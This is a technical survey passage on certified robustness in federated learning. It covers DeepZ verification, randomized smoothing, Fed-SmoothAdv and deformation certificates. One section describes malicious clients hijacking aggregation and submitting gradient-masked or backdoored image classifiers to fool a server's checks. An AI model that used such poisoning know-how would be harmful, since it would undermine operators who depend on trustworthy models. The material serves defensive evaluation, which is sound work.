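The server uses the upper end of each difference's range, so the loss is the largest lead for a wrong class that the verifier cannot rule out. The loss is zero when the verifier certifies the image as correct. In the example above, the loss is zero when $b = 0.3$, but it is 0.15 when $b = 0.1$.

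The experiments had 500 clients, of which 175 were malicious. In each round, the server picked five at random and took the median of each parameter instead of the average. The median tolerates two malicious clients out of five, but three that submit the same values determine every parameter. With these numbers, three or more of the five are malicious in about 23% of rounds. If only 5% of all clients were malicious, this would still happen in about one round in a thousand. The attackers waited for such a round near the end of training and then substituted their own model. Qi and colleagues noted in 2025 that most methods for federated adversarial training still assume honest clients.

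The clients trained with PGD at an L-infinity radius of 0.25 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The server set aside 1,000 MNIST images and 100 CIFAR-10 images for certification. Zizzo and colleagues chose these numbers so that certification took a similar amount of computing time on both datasets. The server measured clean and attacked accuracy on 5,000 further images. It accepted a model only if clean, attacked and certified accuracy were each at least 90% of their values in the previous round and the certifiable loss had changed by at most 10%. Otherwise it skipped the round.

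Skipping a round also discards the updates of any honest clients in it. Taken literally, the rule would reject a model whose loss improved by more than 10%, which probably happens often early in training. Zizzo and colleagues do not report how often the rule would reject an honest round.

### Certified accuracy of the honest models

The honestly trained MNIST model had a clean accuracy of 98.78% and an attacked accuracy of 92.03% at 0.25. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 72.71% and 40.24% at 8/255. DeepZ could certify this much:

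| Dataset | L-infinity radius | Certified accuracy | Mean certifiable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.4% | 0.15 |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 33.4% | 2.72 |
| MNIST | 0.25 | 0% | 32.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 60% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0% | 596 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0% | 5,400 |

The MNIST certificates are informative at a radius of 0.1, where they put true robust accuracy between 91.4% and the clean accuracy of 98.78%. At 0.25, the radius used in training, it could be anything from zero to 92.03%. On CIFAR-10, true robust accuracy lies between 60% and 72.71% at 1/255, and between zero and 40.24% at 8/255. These ranges are approximate because the server used different images to measure accuracy and to certify. The 60% is based on only 100 images, so its margin of error is about ten points.

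Adversarial training on the clients produced a model with useful guarantees, but only for much smaller changes to the input than the clients had trained against. On CIFAR-10, the largest radius at which any images were certified was an eighth of the training radius.

Certified accuracy falls so quickly because of the ReLUs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses the same construction, which is exact for linear layers and for ReLUs whose input has a known sign, but needs an extra noise symbol for each ReLU whose input could have either sign. A larger radius leaves more signs unknown, and the later layers combine and magnify the resulting errors. The certifiable loss rises about 220-fold on MNIST as the radius grows 2.5-fold, and about 40,000-fold on CIFAR-10 as the radius grows eightfold.

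### What 0% certified can mean

A certified accuracy of 0% may reflect loose bounds rather than a fragile model. The CIFAR-10 loss of 5,400 suggests that the bounds were very loose, since an ordinary network's class scores rarely differ by more than a few dozen.

Work outside federated learning gives more direct evidence. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) includes experiments on a small adversarially trained MNIST network at a radius of 0.3. A fast method that, like DeepZ, makes a single approximation for each ReLU certified 1.0% of 200 test images, taking about 0.1 seconds per image. Branch and bound certified 70.5%, taking about 21 seconds per image. Branch and bound picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and splits the problem into those two cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter, and the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or runs out of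 time. The network still classified 76.5% of the images correctly under a PGD attack, so its true robust accuracy on them was between 70.5% and 76.5%.

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) later closed that gap. When its verifier has proved one part of the problem, it uses the result to rule out combinations of signs in the other parts. The default version certified 75.5% of the images, and a simpler version certified 76.5%, which equals the upper bound. The network, which had a certified accuracy of 1.0% under fast bounds, therefore had a true robust accuracy of 76.5% on these images.

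The same could be true of the federated MNIST model at 0.25, but checking would require running a tighter verifier on it. The prospects for the CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 are worse. On one CIFAR-10 network, at a radius of only 2/255, the verifier of Zhou and colleagues certified 54.5%, up from 21.5% with fast bounds, against an upper bound of 65.0%. Even a modern verifier certified about 0% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 teachers of Melis and colleagues.

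Verification time matters because the server has to repeat the check every round. Zhou and colleagues' verifier took almost 18 seconds per image on that CIFAR-10 network, so 100 images would take about half an hour. That is a long time to add to every round but reasonable for a single test of the finished model. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) presents a way to tighten the bounds inside the network with less computation during branch and bound. Researchers still use fast verifiers, however. The experiments in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) used DeepZ and boxes but left out DeepPoly, a more elaborate method that was about eight times slower than DeepZ in one test.

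Another option is to train the network so that fast bounds work well on it. Singh and colleagues used DeepZ to certify 37% of the images at 0.3 on a large MNIST network trained this way. Zizzo and colleagues decided against such training in the clients, mainly because it lowers clean accuracy further.

### Models that only appeared robust

Although DeepZ certified nothing at the training radius, the server could still use it to compare models. Zizzo and colleagues built two kinds of tampered model. One, labelled "masked" in the table, had flattened gradients like the model in the Krum experiment. The other was adversarially trained but contained a backdoor whose trigger fit within the training radius. In the table, "small radius" means 0.1 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10, and "full radius" means 0.25 and 8/255.

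| Model | Clean | Attacked, full radius | Certified, small radius | Loss, small radius | Loss, full radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, honest | 98.78% | 92.03% | 91.4% | 0.15 | 32.96 |
| MNIST, masked | 97.23% | 95.22% | 0% | 8,500 | 44,000 |
| MNIST, backdoored | 98.81% | 94.10% | 0% | 50.81 | 202.43 |
| CIFAR-10, honest | 72.71% | 40.24% | 60% | 0.13 | 5,400 |
| CIFAR-10, masked | 78.35% | 44.17% | 0% | 2.1 million | 370 million |
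| CIFAR-10, backdoored | 74.70% | 32.47% | 41% | 1.14 | 15,000 |

On MNIST, both tampered models had higher accuracy under PGD than the honest one, so a server that relied on PGD would have accepted them. The verifier, DeepZ, certified 91.4% of the images for the honest model at 0.1 and none for the others. Masked gradients do not inflate its results, because it computes bounds on the scores without using gradients. At 0.25, certified accuracy was 0% for all three models, and only the certifiable loss distinguished them.

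The CIFAR-10 backdoor is a less convincing success for certification. The backdoored model's attacked accuracy was 19% lower than the honest model's, so the server's 90% rule would have rejected it without a verifier, assuming the previous round's model was about as good as the honest one. The verifier still certified 41% of the backdoored model's images at 1/255. The trigger changes pixels by 6/255, more than those certificates cover, so even a certified image could have been vulnerable to it.

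Only certified accuracy comes with a guarantee. The certifiable loss proves nothing about a model whose images remain uncertified, though the server can use it to notice that a model has changed. The loss also depends on the scale of the class scores, since doubling every score doubles the loss without changing any prediction. The masked models had greatly enlarged scores, which probably explains part of their very large losses.

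On MNIST, an attacker who knew exactly which images the server would certify could defeat a check that used only certified accuracy, but not the full check with 1,000 images. The attempt on CIFAR-10 failed.

The scheme also needs a clean, labelled dataset on the server, which Xiong and colleagues say is rarely available. Later server-side defences were designed to need less. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, still assume a trusted dataset, which they use to compare the clients' losses. Their method needs only one honest client besides the server. In *FedFG* (2026), the server tests each client's classifier on synthetic features and filters out clients whose predictions differ too much from the rest. Neither method computes certificates, so a model that passes may still have adversarial examples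 near every input.

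## Randomized smoothing with adversarial training in the clients

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. Unlike DeepZ, it doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. When the noise is Gaussian, a theorem gives a distance within which no attacker can change the answer returned. *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to federated learning, with clients training on adversarial examples designed to change this most common answer.

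### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let $f$ be the trained network, or base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose when the image carries Gaussian noise $\eta$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Randomized smoothing adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each value in the image. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a typical value moves by about 64 of 255 brightness steps. Across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has an L2 norm of about 13.9.

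An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ moves the centre of this cloud of noisy images. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The network then receives nearly the same mix of noisy images as before, and the vote shares can change only a little. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how little. Suppose that the top class wins with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class has probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every change with an L2 length below

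$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability about 0.9.

The proof looks for the worst network that fits the known vote shares. Take any point $z$ and compare how likely it is under the new cloud and under the old one:

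$$\frac{\text{density around } x+\delta}{\text{density around } x} = \exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\delta\cdot(z-x) - \|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. To make the top class lose as much as possible, the worst network assigns it the points where the ratio is lowest. Those are all the points on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. (This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.) For the top class to have probability $p_A$ at $x$, the boundary must lie a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ beyond $x$. Moving the centre towards it by $\|\delta\|_2$ reduces the probability of the top class to

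$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

By the same argument, the probability of any other class is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The top class remains the most probable as long as its lower bound is larger than this upper bound, and solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives $R$.

Take $\sigma = 0.25$, with $p_A$ at least 0.9 and $p_B$ at most 0.1. Then

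$$R = \frac{0.25}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32$$

If the attacker moves the image by 0.2, the top class still has at least 68% of the vote and no other class has more than 32%. At 0.32, both bounds reach 50%. This certificate covers an attacker who changes one colour value by 81 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about one and a half steps each.

No formula can certify a larger radius from the same information. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any change longer than $R$, some network with these vote shares would give a different answer. A particular network may still be stable far beyond $R$. They construct an example in which $g$ gives the same answer everywhere, although the formula certifies only a tiny radius.

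The theorem holds for any classifier $f$, including a network that a server has averaged from its clients' models. Certification starts from the finished model, so there is no need to show that a proof survives the averaging. It needs no data beyond the image itself, so a client can certify a prediction on its own device.

### The failure probability

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on its probability. About 90,300 votes for that class establish $p_A \ge 0.9$ with 99.9% confidence. They set $p_B$ to $1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If the lower bound on $p_A$ is 0.5 or less, the procedure abstains and the image counts as uncertified.

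The failure probability $\alpha$ is the chance that the procedure issues a false certificate for an image because of unlucky noise, not the chance that an attack succeeds. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and 10,000 test images, the procedure would issue at most ten false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or 0.99993. The largest possible radius is therefore about $3.8\sigma$, which is 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.25$.

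A certificate describes the ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a device in use can only count a limited number. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this within the certified radius. A change slightly shorter than $R$ may bring the vote close to a tie, and a procedure that abstains from close votes will then often give no answer.

Certification is slow because each image needs many passes through the network. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaces up to 10,000 of these passes with one pass through a second network that predicts the vote. Its guarantee requires new images to come from the same distribution as a calibration set, which may not be true for clients with non-IID data.

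### SmoothAdv

The theorem holds for any network, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies noisy images correctly. Ordinary training includes no such images, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images, with the same $\sigma$ they later used for the vote. SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, also trains the network on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

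A vote count has no useful gradient, so SmoothAdv works with the network's class probabilities $F_\theta$. Their average over the noise is $G_\theta(x) = E[F_\theta(x+\eta)]$, and the training objective for an image $x$ of class $y$ is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; -\log G_\theta(x')_y$$

The order of the logarithm and the average matters. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another. The average probability is 0.455, which gives a loss of 0.79. Averaging the two losses instead would give 2.36, almost all of it from the second copy. An attacker who maximised that average could concentrate on making a few copies fail very badly, although each copy has only one vote. Cohen and colleagues had tried the average of the losses and found the attack ineffective.

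The attack needs the gradient of an average over infinitely many noisy copies, so it has to estimate it from $m$ of them. Chen and colleagues tested two estimators. The "stochastic" one replaces the average by a sample and differentiates through the network:

$$\nabla_{x'}\left[-\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}F_\theta(x'+\eta_i)_y\right)\right]$$

Each attack step then requires a forward and a backward pass for every copy. The "one-point" estimator needs only forward passes:

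$$\nabla_{x'}\,G_\theta(x')_y \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\eta_i}{\sigma^2}\,F_\theta(x'+\eta_i)_y$$

The estimate weights each noise vector by the probability that the network assigns to the correct class on that noisy copy. With enough copies, the weighted average points towards images that the network classifies correctly more often, so the attacker moves in the opposite direction. The estimate is right on average but varies a lot from sample to sample. Salman and colleagues tested it as an attack on finished models and found it "quite weak", probably because of this variation.

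### Fed-SmoothAdv

Chen and colleagues put SmoothAdv inside federated averaging and called the result Fed-SmoothAdv. The server's part stays the same, and certification takes place after training. For every minibatch, a client does the following:

1. It draws $m$ noise vectors for each image.
2. It attacks the smoothed version of its local model with projected gradient steps, using those noise vectors to estimate the gradient, and so obtains an altered image $\hat{x}$.
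3. It adds the same noise vectors to $\hat{x}$, which gives $m$ noisy adversarial images with the original label.
4. It updates its parameters on these images.

Chen and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older, fairly simple image network, on CIFAR-10. They simulated 1,000 devices with 500 samples each and selected 10% of the devices in each of 150 rounds. In each round, a selected device trained on 20 minibatches of 30 images, with two noise vectors per image and two attack steps. The noise level was 0.12, 0.25 or 0.5. The attack radius was 64, 128 or 256, presumably in brightness steps, so 128 would mean an L2 radius of about 0.5.

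The centralized baseline trained on 1,000 minibatches of 60 images for each federated round, so both versions processed 60,000 images per round. But the centralized model made far more consecutive updates, because each device took only about 20 steps before averaging.

Chen and colleagues plotted certified accuracy against the radius and gave no table of values. They describe the federated curves as slightly lower than the centralized ones but reasonably close. A higher noise level lowered certified accuracy at small radii and extended the curve to larger ones. Changing the mix of classes or the estimator made no noticeable difference. According to the paper, the one-point estimator made training two to three times faster.

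The paper gives no table of running times for that speed-up, and a rough count suggests a smaller one. For each image, the stochastic version makes four forward and four backward passes to build the attack, then two of each to train. The one-point version drops the four backward passes of the attack. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the total falls from 18 units to 10, a factor of 1.8. Counting only the attack step would give a factor of three.

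### What the adversarial examples contributed

Chen and colleagues tested which parts of Fed-SmoothAdv mattered by comparing it with ordinary training and with adversarial training against the unsmoothed network. Both alternatives had much lower certified accuracy. They concluded that adversarial training of the smoothed classifier is critical.

The comparison can't support that conclusion, because Fed-SmoothAdv, unlike either alternative, both attacks the smoothed classifier and trains on noisy images. Chen and colleagues did not test clients that train on noisy images without any attack. A network trained without noise will probably do badly in a vote over noisy copies, however else it was trained, so training on noisy images alone might account for most of the gap.

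Other details of the experiment support the same conclusion. Salman and colleagues set the length of an attack step to $2\varepsilon/T$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius and $T$ is the number of steps, so with two steps and a radius of 0.5, each step is 0.5 long. Chen and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 and did not report in the paper whether they rescaled the gradient to length one, as is usual for L2 attacks. If they did, two steps could move an image by at most 0.02, or 4% of the radius. Without rescaling, the distance would depend on the size of the gradient and could be quite different for the two estimators.

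The direction of the one-point attack is even more doubtful. With two noise vectors, which the client reuses for every step, the attack can't leave the plane they span. A random plane in 3,072 dimensions captures only about 2.6% of the length of a given gradient. The attack also moves the image against the noise vectors, and the client then adds them back for training, so the main effect is to weaken the noise very slightly.

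Although this attack was close to random, it produced almost the same certified accuracy as the stochastic estimator. Chen and colleagues present this as a success for the faster method, but the result would also be expected if neither attack contributed much. In that case the clients could drop the attack, and by the count above the work per image would fall from 10 units to 6.

Studies of centralized training provide good evidence that a properly tuned attack helps. Salman and colleagues compared SmoothAdv with noise alone, with ordinary PGD training, and with PGD training followed by noise. They used two attack steps and a single noise vector. SmoothAdv had the highest certified accuracy overall, and using more noise vectors during training tended to raise it further. The adversarial part of Fed-SmoothAdv might therefore work well with longer steps, but Chen and colleagues did not test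 this in their experiment.

Chen and colleagues measured how much smoothing could certify for the clients' model, so their results do not show that ordinary adversarial training made the model less robust. Smoothing certifies the vote over noisy copies of an image, while someone who deploys an adversarially trained network would normally use the network itself. That network could resist attacks on clean images quite well and still fail on noisy ones. Salman and colleagues likewise say that ordinary adversarial training gives good accuracy under attack but does not prepare a network for smoothing.

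Chen and colleagues also don't report accuracy under attack, which would give an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Their results therefore give only a lower bound for Fed-SmoothAdv, and neither bound for the adversarially trained network used without noise.

### Why differing data seemed not to matter

The finding about non-IID data is surprising because, in experiments by Shah and colleagues, a strong skew lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models under attack by six to eight points. Chen and colleagues gave each device a main class and drew a share $\gamma$ of its samples from that class, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine. They tested $\gamma = 0.1$, which gives every class an equal share, and $\gamma = 0.5$, which gives a device 250 images of its main class and about 28 of each of the others.

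This skew is fairly mild compared with Shah and colleagues' split, in which two classes made up 92% of a client's data and each of the other eight only 1%. The difference matters because most minibatches of 30 include a class that has 28 images in a client's dataset of 500.

The training schedule also limited drift. Chen and colleagues' devices took about 20 steps between averages, whereas Shah and colleagues' five clients each made a full pass over roughly 10,000 images, or more than 300 steps. In a typical round, each class was the main one for about ten of the 100 selected devices, so much of their bias would have cancelled out in the average. Averaging cancels much less bias when there are only five clients, each specialising in its own two classes. Zhu and colleagues found that drift grows with the strength of the attack that clients train against, so if the attacks were as weak as the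 step size suggests, they would have caused little extra drift.

A thousand devices with 500 samples each hold 500,000 samples, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so each image must appear on ten devices on average. Without this reuse, each device would have 50 images, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ it would have fewer than three from each class other than its main one.

Reusing images across clients makes their datasets more alike than those of a thousand phones with private photographs would be. If the devices drew their samples at random, the 100 devices in a single round would together hold about 63% of the dataset. The results therefore show that Fed-SmoothAdv tolerates a moderate skew among overlapping datasets with frequent averaging, but they provide little evidence about harsher splits. The reuse does not make the comparison with centralized training unfair, since both methods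 draw on the same 50,000 images.

### The price of more noise

A recent centralized comparison, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), includes the noise-only baseline that Chen and colleagues left out and shows how accuracy falls as the noise level rises. It reports these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, where a radius of zero means accuracy on unaltered images.

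| $\sigma$ | Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise only | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 32.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 47.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Noise only | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 0% |
| 1.0 | Noise only | 51.5% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 29.4% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
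| 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 43.7% | 40.3% | 36.9% | 33.8% | 30.5% | 24.0% | 18.4% |

With noise-only training, raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about 30 points, but it also raises the largest radius that can be certified from 0.95 to 3.8. The zeros in the table occur because the radii exceed this limit, so they do not show whether the models are vulnerable at those radii.

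A classifier that always predicts "ship", whatever the image, is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images. Because its prediction never changes, its certified accuracy is 10% at every radius up to the limit. The noise-only models fall below this baseline at a radius of 1.5 with $\sigma = 0.5$, and at 2.0 with $\sigma = 1.0$.

SmoothAdv improves accuracy at large radii but reduces it at small ones. At $\sigma = 0.25$, it lowers accuracy by eight points on unaltered images, makes little difference at a radius of 0.25, and raises accuracy by 15 points at 0.75. Sun and colleagues report a second set of noise-only results at $\sigma = 0.5$ that are about three points lower than the first in several columns, so differences of that size are not reliable.

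The gain from SmoothAdv also depends on how strong the noise-only baseline is. Salman and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 58% at a radius of 0.5 without extra training data, compared with 43% for Cohen and colleagues' noise-only models. In the table above, the gap at that radius is only seven points, mostly because the noise-only model does better. Sun and colleagues trained that model on four noisy copies of each image at a time. A fair test of Fed-SmoothAdv would need a baseline at least that strong.

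Sun and colleagues also explain why accuracy at small radii suffers. The radius grows very quickly as $p_A$ approaches one. At $\sigma = 1$, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Training for large radii therefore tends to focus on images that the network already classifies well. In their measurements, gradients from easy images were 0.45 times as large as those from hard images for a model trained only with noise, but equally large for a model trained with SmoothAdv. The average certified radius, a common summary metric, increases with this shift and can hide the loss on hard images. Chen and colleagues avoided that problem by plotting the whole curve of accuracy against radius.

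For small changes, smoothing can give certificates with little loss of accuracy. An L2 radius of 0.435 covers every L-infinity change of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10. At that radius, the best model of Salman and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 68.2%, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 86.2%. The certified student of Melis and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 65.08% at 2/255 and an accuracy of 79.21% on unaltered images. Salman and colleagues picked the best of many models, including some trained with extra images, and their certificates have some probability of being wrong. Still, smoothing loses its advantage only at larger L-infinity radii such as 8/255.

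The clients in a federation have to choose the training noise level $\sigma$ together. Each client can smooth the finished model with a different $\sigma$ and its certificates will still be valid, but the model will work best at the level used in training. Training with enough noise to give one hospital a large certified radius would therefore lower accuracy for every other participant.

### Noise shaped to the image

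Ordinary smoothing adds equally strong noise to every pixel, although some pixels matter more to the classification than others. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, let the noise vary. Their method, UCAN, multiplies the noise on value $i$ by its own factor $s_i$, and a separate procedure, in two of their three versions a neural network, chooses the factors. If $R$ is the radius that the usual formula gives for the resulting vote shares, the certificate covers every change with

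$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{s_i}\right)^2} \le R$$

The certified region now extends further in the directions where the noise is stronger. If the factors range from 0.5 to 2 and $R$ is 0.32, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same when an attacker changes a single value by up to 0.64 where the factor is 2, but only up to 0.16 where it is 0.5. The L2 radius guaranteed in all directions is $R$ times the smallest factor, which here is 0.16. UCAN increases this radius only if the better-placed noise raises $p_A$ enough to compensate for that factor.

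Hong and colleagues report improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These improvements are relative, so a rise from 10% to about 28% would be an improvement of 182.6%. Large relative gains are easier to get at large radii because certified accuracy is low there, as the table shows.

Choosing the noise separately for each image can break the guarantee. The proof for ordinary smoothing assumes the same noise around $x$ and $x+\delta$. If the procedure chooses different noise for the altered image, the two votes come from different classifiers and the proof no longer applies. Sun and colleagues warn that early methods of this kind usually broke the guarantee, though they cite newer ones that are sound. Hong and colleagues give a proof for their own approach. To use it together, clients would have to agree on the factors or train the network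 that chooses them, in addition to training the classifier.

Other kinds of noise do not remove the difficulty with L-infinity changes. Hong and colleagues list formulas for the certified radius under several kinds. With $p_A = 0.9$ and a standard deviation of 0.25 for each value, Gaussian noise certifies an L-infinity radius of about 0.0058 on a CIFAR-10 image, while uniform noise with the same standard deviation certifies about 0.00014.

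## Noise augmentation, averaging and personalized models

Clients can also prepare a model for smoothing by adding random noise to their training images and otherwise training as usual, without running any attack. Chen and colleagues left this option out of their experiments on Fed-SmoothAdv. In *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) used it for all their clients. They asked whether averaging the clients' models improves certified accuracy, and whether each client should then adapt the averaged model to its own data.

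### One noisy copy per image

For each training image $x$ of class $y$, the client draws a single noise vector $\eta$, adds it to the image and trains on the result with the original label. It therefore minimises the average loss over the noise, which is never smaller than the loss of the smoothed classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[-\log F_\theta(x+\eta)_y\big] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[F_\theta(x+\eta)_y\big]$$

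This follows from the convexity of the negative logarithm, and it means a client that makes the left side small also makes the right side small.

Alfarra and colleagues chose this simple method to separate the effect of federation from that of more elaborate training. It also works with secure aggregation, which hides individual clients' updates from the server. One noisy copy per image is a fairly weak form of noise training, and Sun and colleagues used four for their noise-only models. The certified accuracies that Alfarra and colleagues report are therefore probably lower than noise training can reach.

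The study does not include adversarial training or report accuracy under attack. Comparing it with Chen and colleagues' study can't isolate the effect of adding an attack to noise augmentation in federated training, because the two studies use different networks, numbers of clients and ways of splitting the data.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) question whether training needs noise at all in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They object that noise adds computation to training, can lower accuracy on unaltered images, and undermines the idea that smoothing can be applied to a finished model. They replace most of the sampling with an analytic calculation and report stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without training on noisy images. If that also holds for models averaged from many clients, the clients could train without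 added noise.

### Certificates for rotation and translation

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values a great deal, so an L2 certificate covers hardly any rotations. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, extended smoothing to such changes by moving the noise from the pixels' values to their positions. To certify a rotation, the classifier votes over many copies of the image, each turned by a random angle between $-a$ and $a$. If the top class has a share of at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, the vote stays the same for every rotation $\theta$ with

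$$|\theta| < a\,(p_A - p_B)$$

The reason is simpler than for Gaussian noise. Rotating the image by $\theta$ shifts the range of angles from $[-a, a]$ to $[\theta-a, \theta+a]$, and the two ranges overlap except for a fraction $|\theta|/2a$ at one end. At worst, the top class loses that fraction of the vote and a single rival gains it, so the top class stays ahead if its lead $p_A - p_B$ exceeds $|\theta|/a$. With $a = 30°$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certificate covers rotations below 24°. At 24°, 40% of the range is new, so the two classes could tie at 50%.

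For translations, DeformRS adds Gaussian noise to the horizontal and vertical shifts. It uses the same radius formula as for pixel noise, but the radius is now the distance the image can shift. The coordinates run from −1 to 1, so a noise level of 0.1 corresponds to about 1.6 pixels along each axis of a CIFAR-10 image. At that level, DeformRS can certify shifts of up to about six pixels with 100,000 noisy copies.

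In centralized training on CIFAR-10, DeformRS certified 91.82% of the images for rotations of up to 10° and 88.80% for shifts of up to five pixels. These figures are much higher than for pixel noise because the attacker controls only one or two numbers. Another version of DeformRS, which lets every pixel move independently, certified about 60% of the images at an L2 radius of two pixels. That radius covers only tiny deformations, since shifting a whole 32 × 32 image by two pixels moves each of its 1,024 pixels by two, giving an L2 length of 64.

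A rotation certificate covers only rotation. It does not cover an attacker who also shifts the image or changes a single pixel. Combinations of transformations can be certified, but this is harder. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.41% for rotations of up to 10° combined with scaling of up to 20% and shifts of about five pixels.

The proof also treats the attacker's rotation and the random one as a single rotation of the original image. But a rotated grid of pixels doesn't line up with the old one, so software has to interpolate the new values. If someone uploads an already rotated picture, it has been interpolated once, and the classifier will interpolate it again when it makes its copies. The result is similar to a single rotation but not identical, so the proof does not strictly apply. It also does not strictly apply to a photograph taken with a tilted camera. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues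 do state that their attacker has access only to the parameters of the transformation.

### Averaging compared with training alone

Alfarra and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They split the images at random among the clients, without overlap. On CIFAR-10, each client had 12,500 training images with four clients, 5,000 with ten and 2,500 with twenty. Federated training took 45 rounds, with two passes over the local data per round. Clients that trained alone also made 90 passes.

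The noise level was 0.1 or 0.5 for rotation and translation, and 0.12 or 0.5 for pixel noise. For each client, they certified 500 images with the usual 100,000 noisy or rotated copies and a failure probability of 0.001, then averaged the resulting curves over the clients.

With four clients, each client could train an accurate and robust model on its own. With ten or twenty, federated training improved certified robustness by "over 20%". Alfarra and colleagues present the results as curves and do not specify whether they mean percentage points or a relative gain. For example, a certified accuracy of 50% would rise to more than 70% if they mean percentage points, or to more than 60% if they mean a relative gain.

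The 20% comes from a comparison that used rotation certificates. Repeating the comparison with translations, for four and ten clients, showed the same trend. Neither comparison covers small changes to pixel values, so the 20% does not measure a gain in robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

Part of the gain probably comes from higher ordinary accuracy, because a network that has learned poorly from 2,500 images will have low certified accuracy at every radius. Comparing the share of correctly classified images that each model certifies could separate this effect from robustness. Certified accuracy combines the two, however, and is more useful to a client deciding whether to join the federation.

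Averaging also made the clients' results more equal. As the number of clients grew, the gap between the best and worst client became much larger for local training than for federated training. Some spread would appear by chance, because with 500 images per client, a certified accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. But the same margin applies to the federated results, so it can't explain why the local ones varied more.

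The random split limits how far these findings apply. Alfarra and colleagues describe it as the best case for local training, because each client's images are representative of the whole dataset. It also favours averaging, since models trained on similar data drift apart less. With non-IID data, a client that mostly sees two classes might do well alone on its own test images, while the federated model might suffer from drift as Shah and colleagues' models did. The advantage of federated training could then be larger or smaller than 20%. The experiments also use few clients, so the findings apply better to a group of hospitals than to a network of phones.

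### Robust fine-tuning of an ordinary model

In practice, some clients may not care about robustness, or may want it against different changes to the input. Alfarra and colleagues therefore had ten clients train a global model without noise or deformations. Each client then fine-tuned the model on its own data with pixel noise, rotations or translations. This personalization raised certified accuracy for all three kinds of change and at both noise levels.

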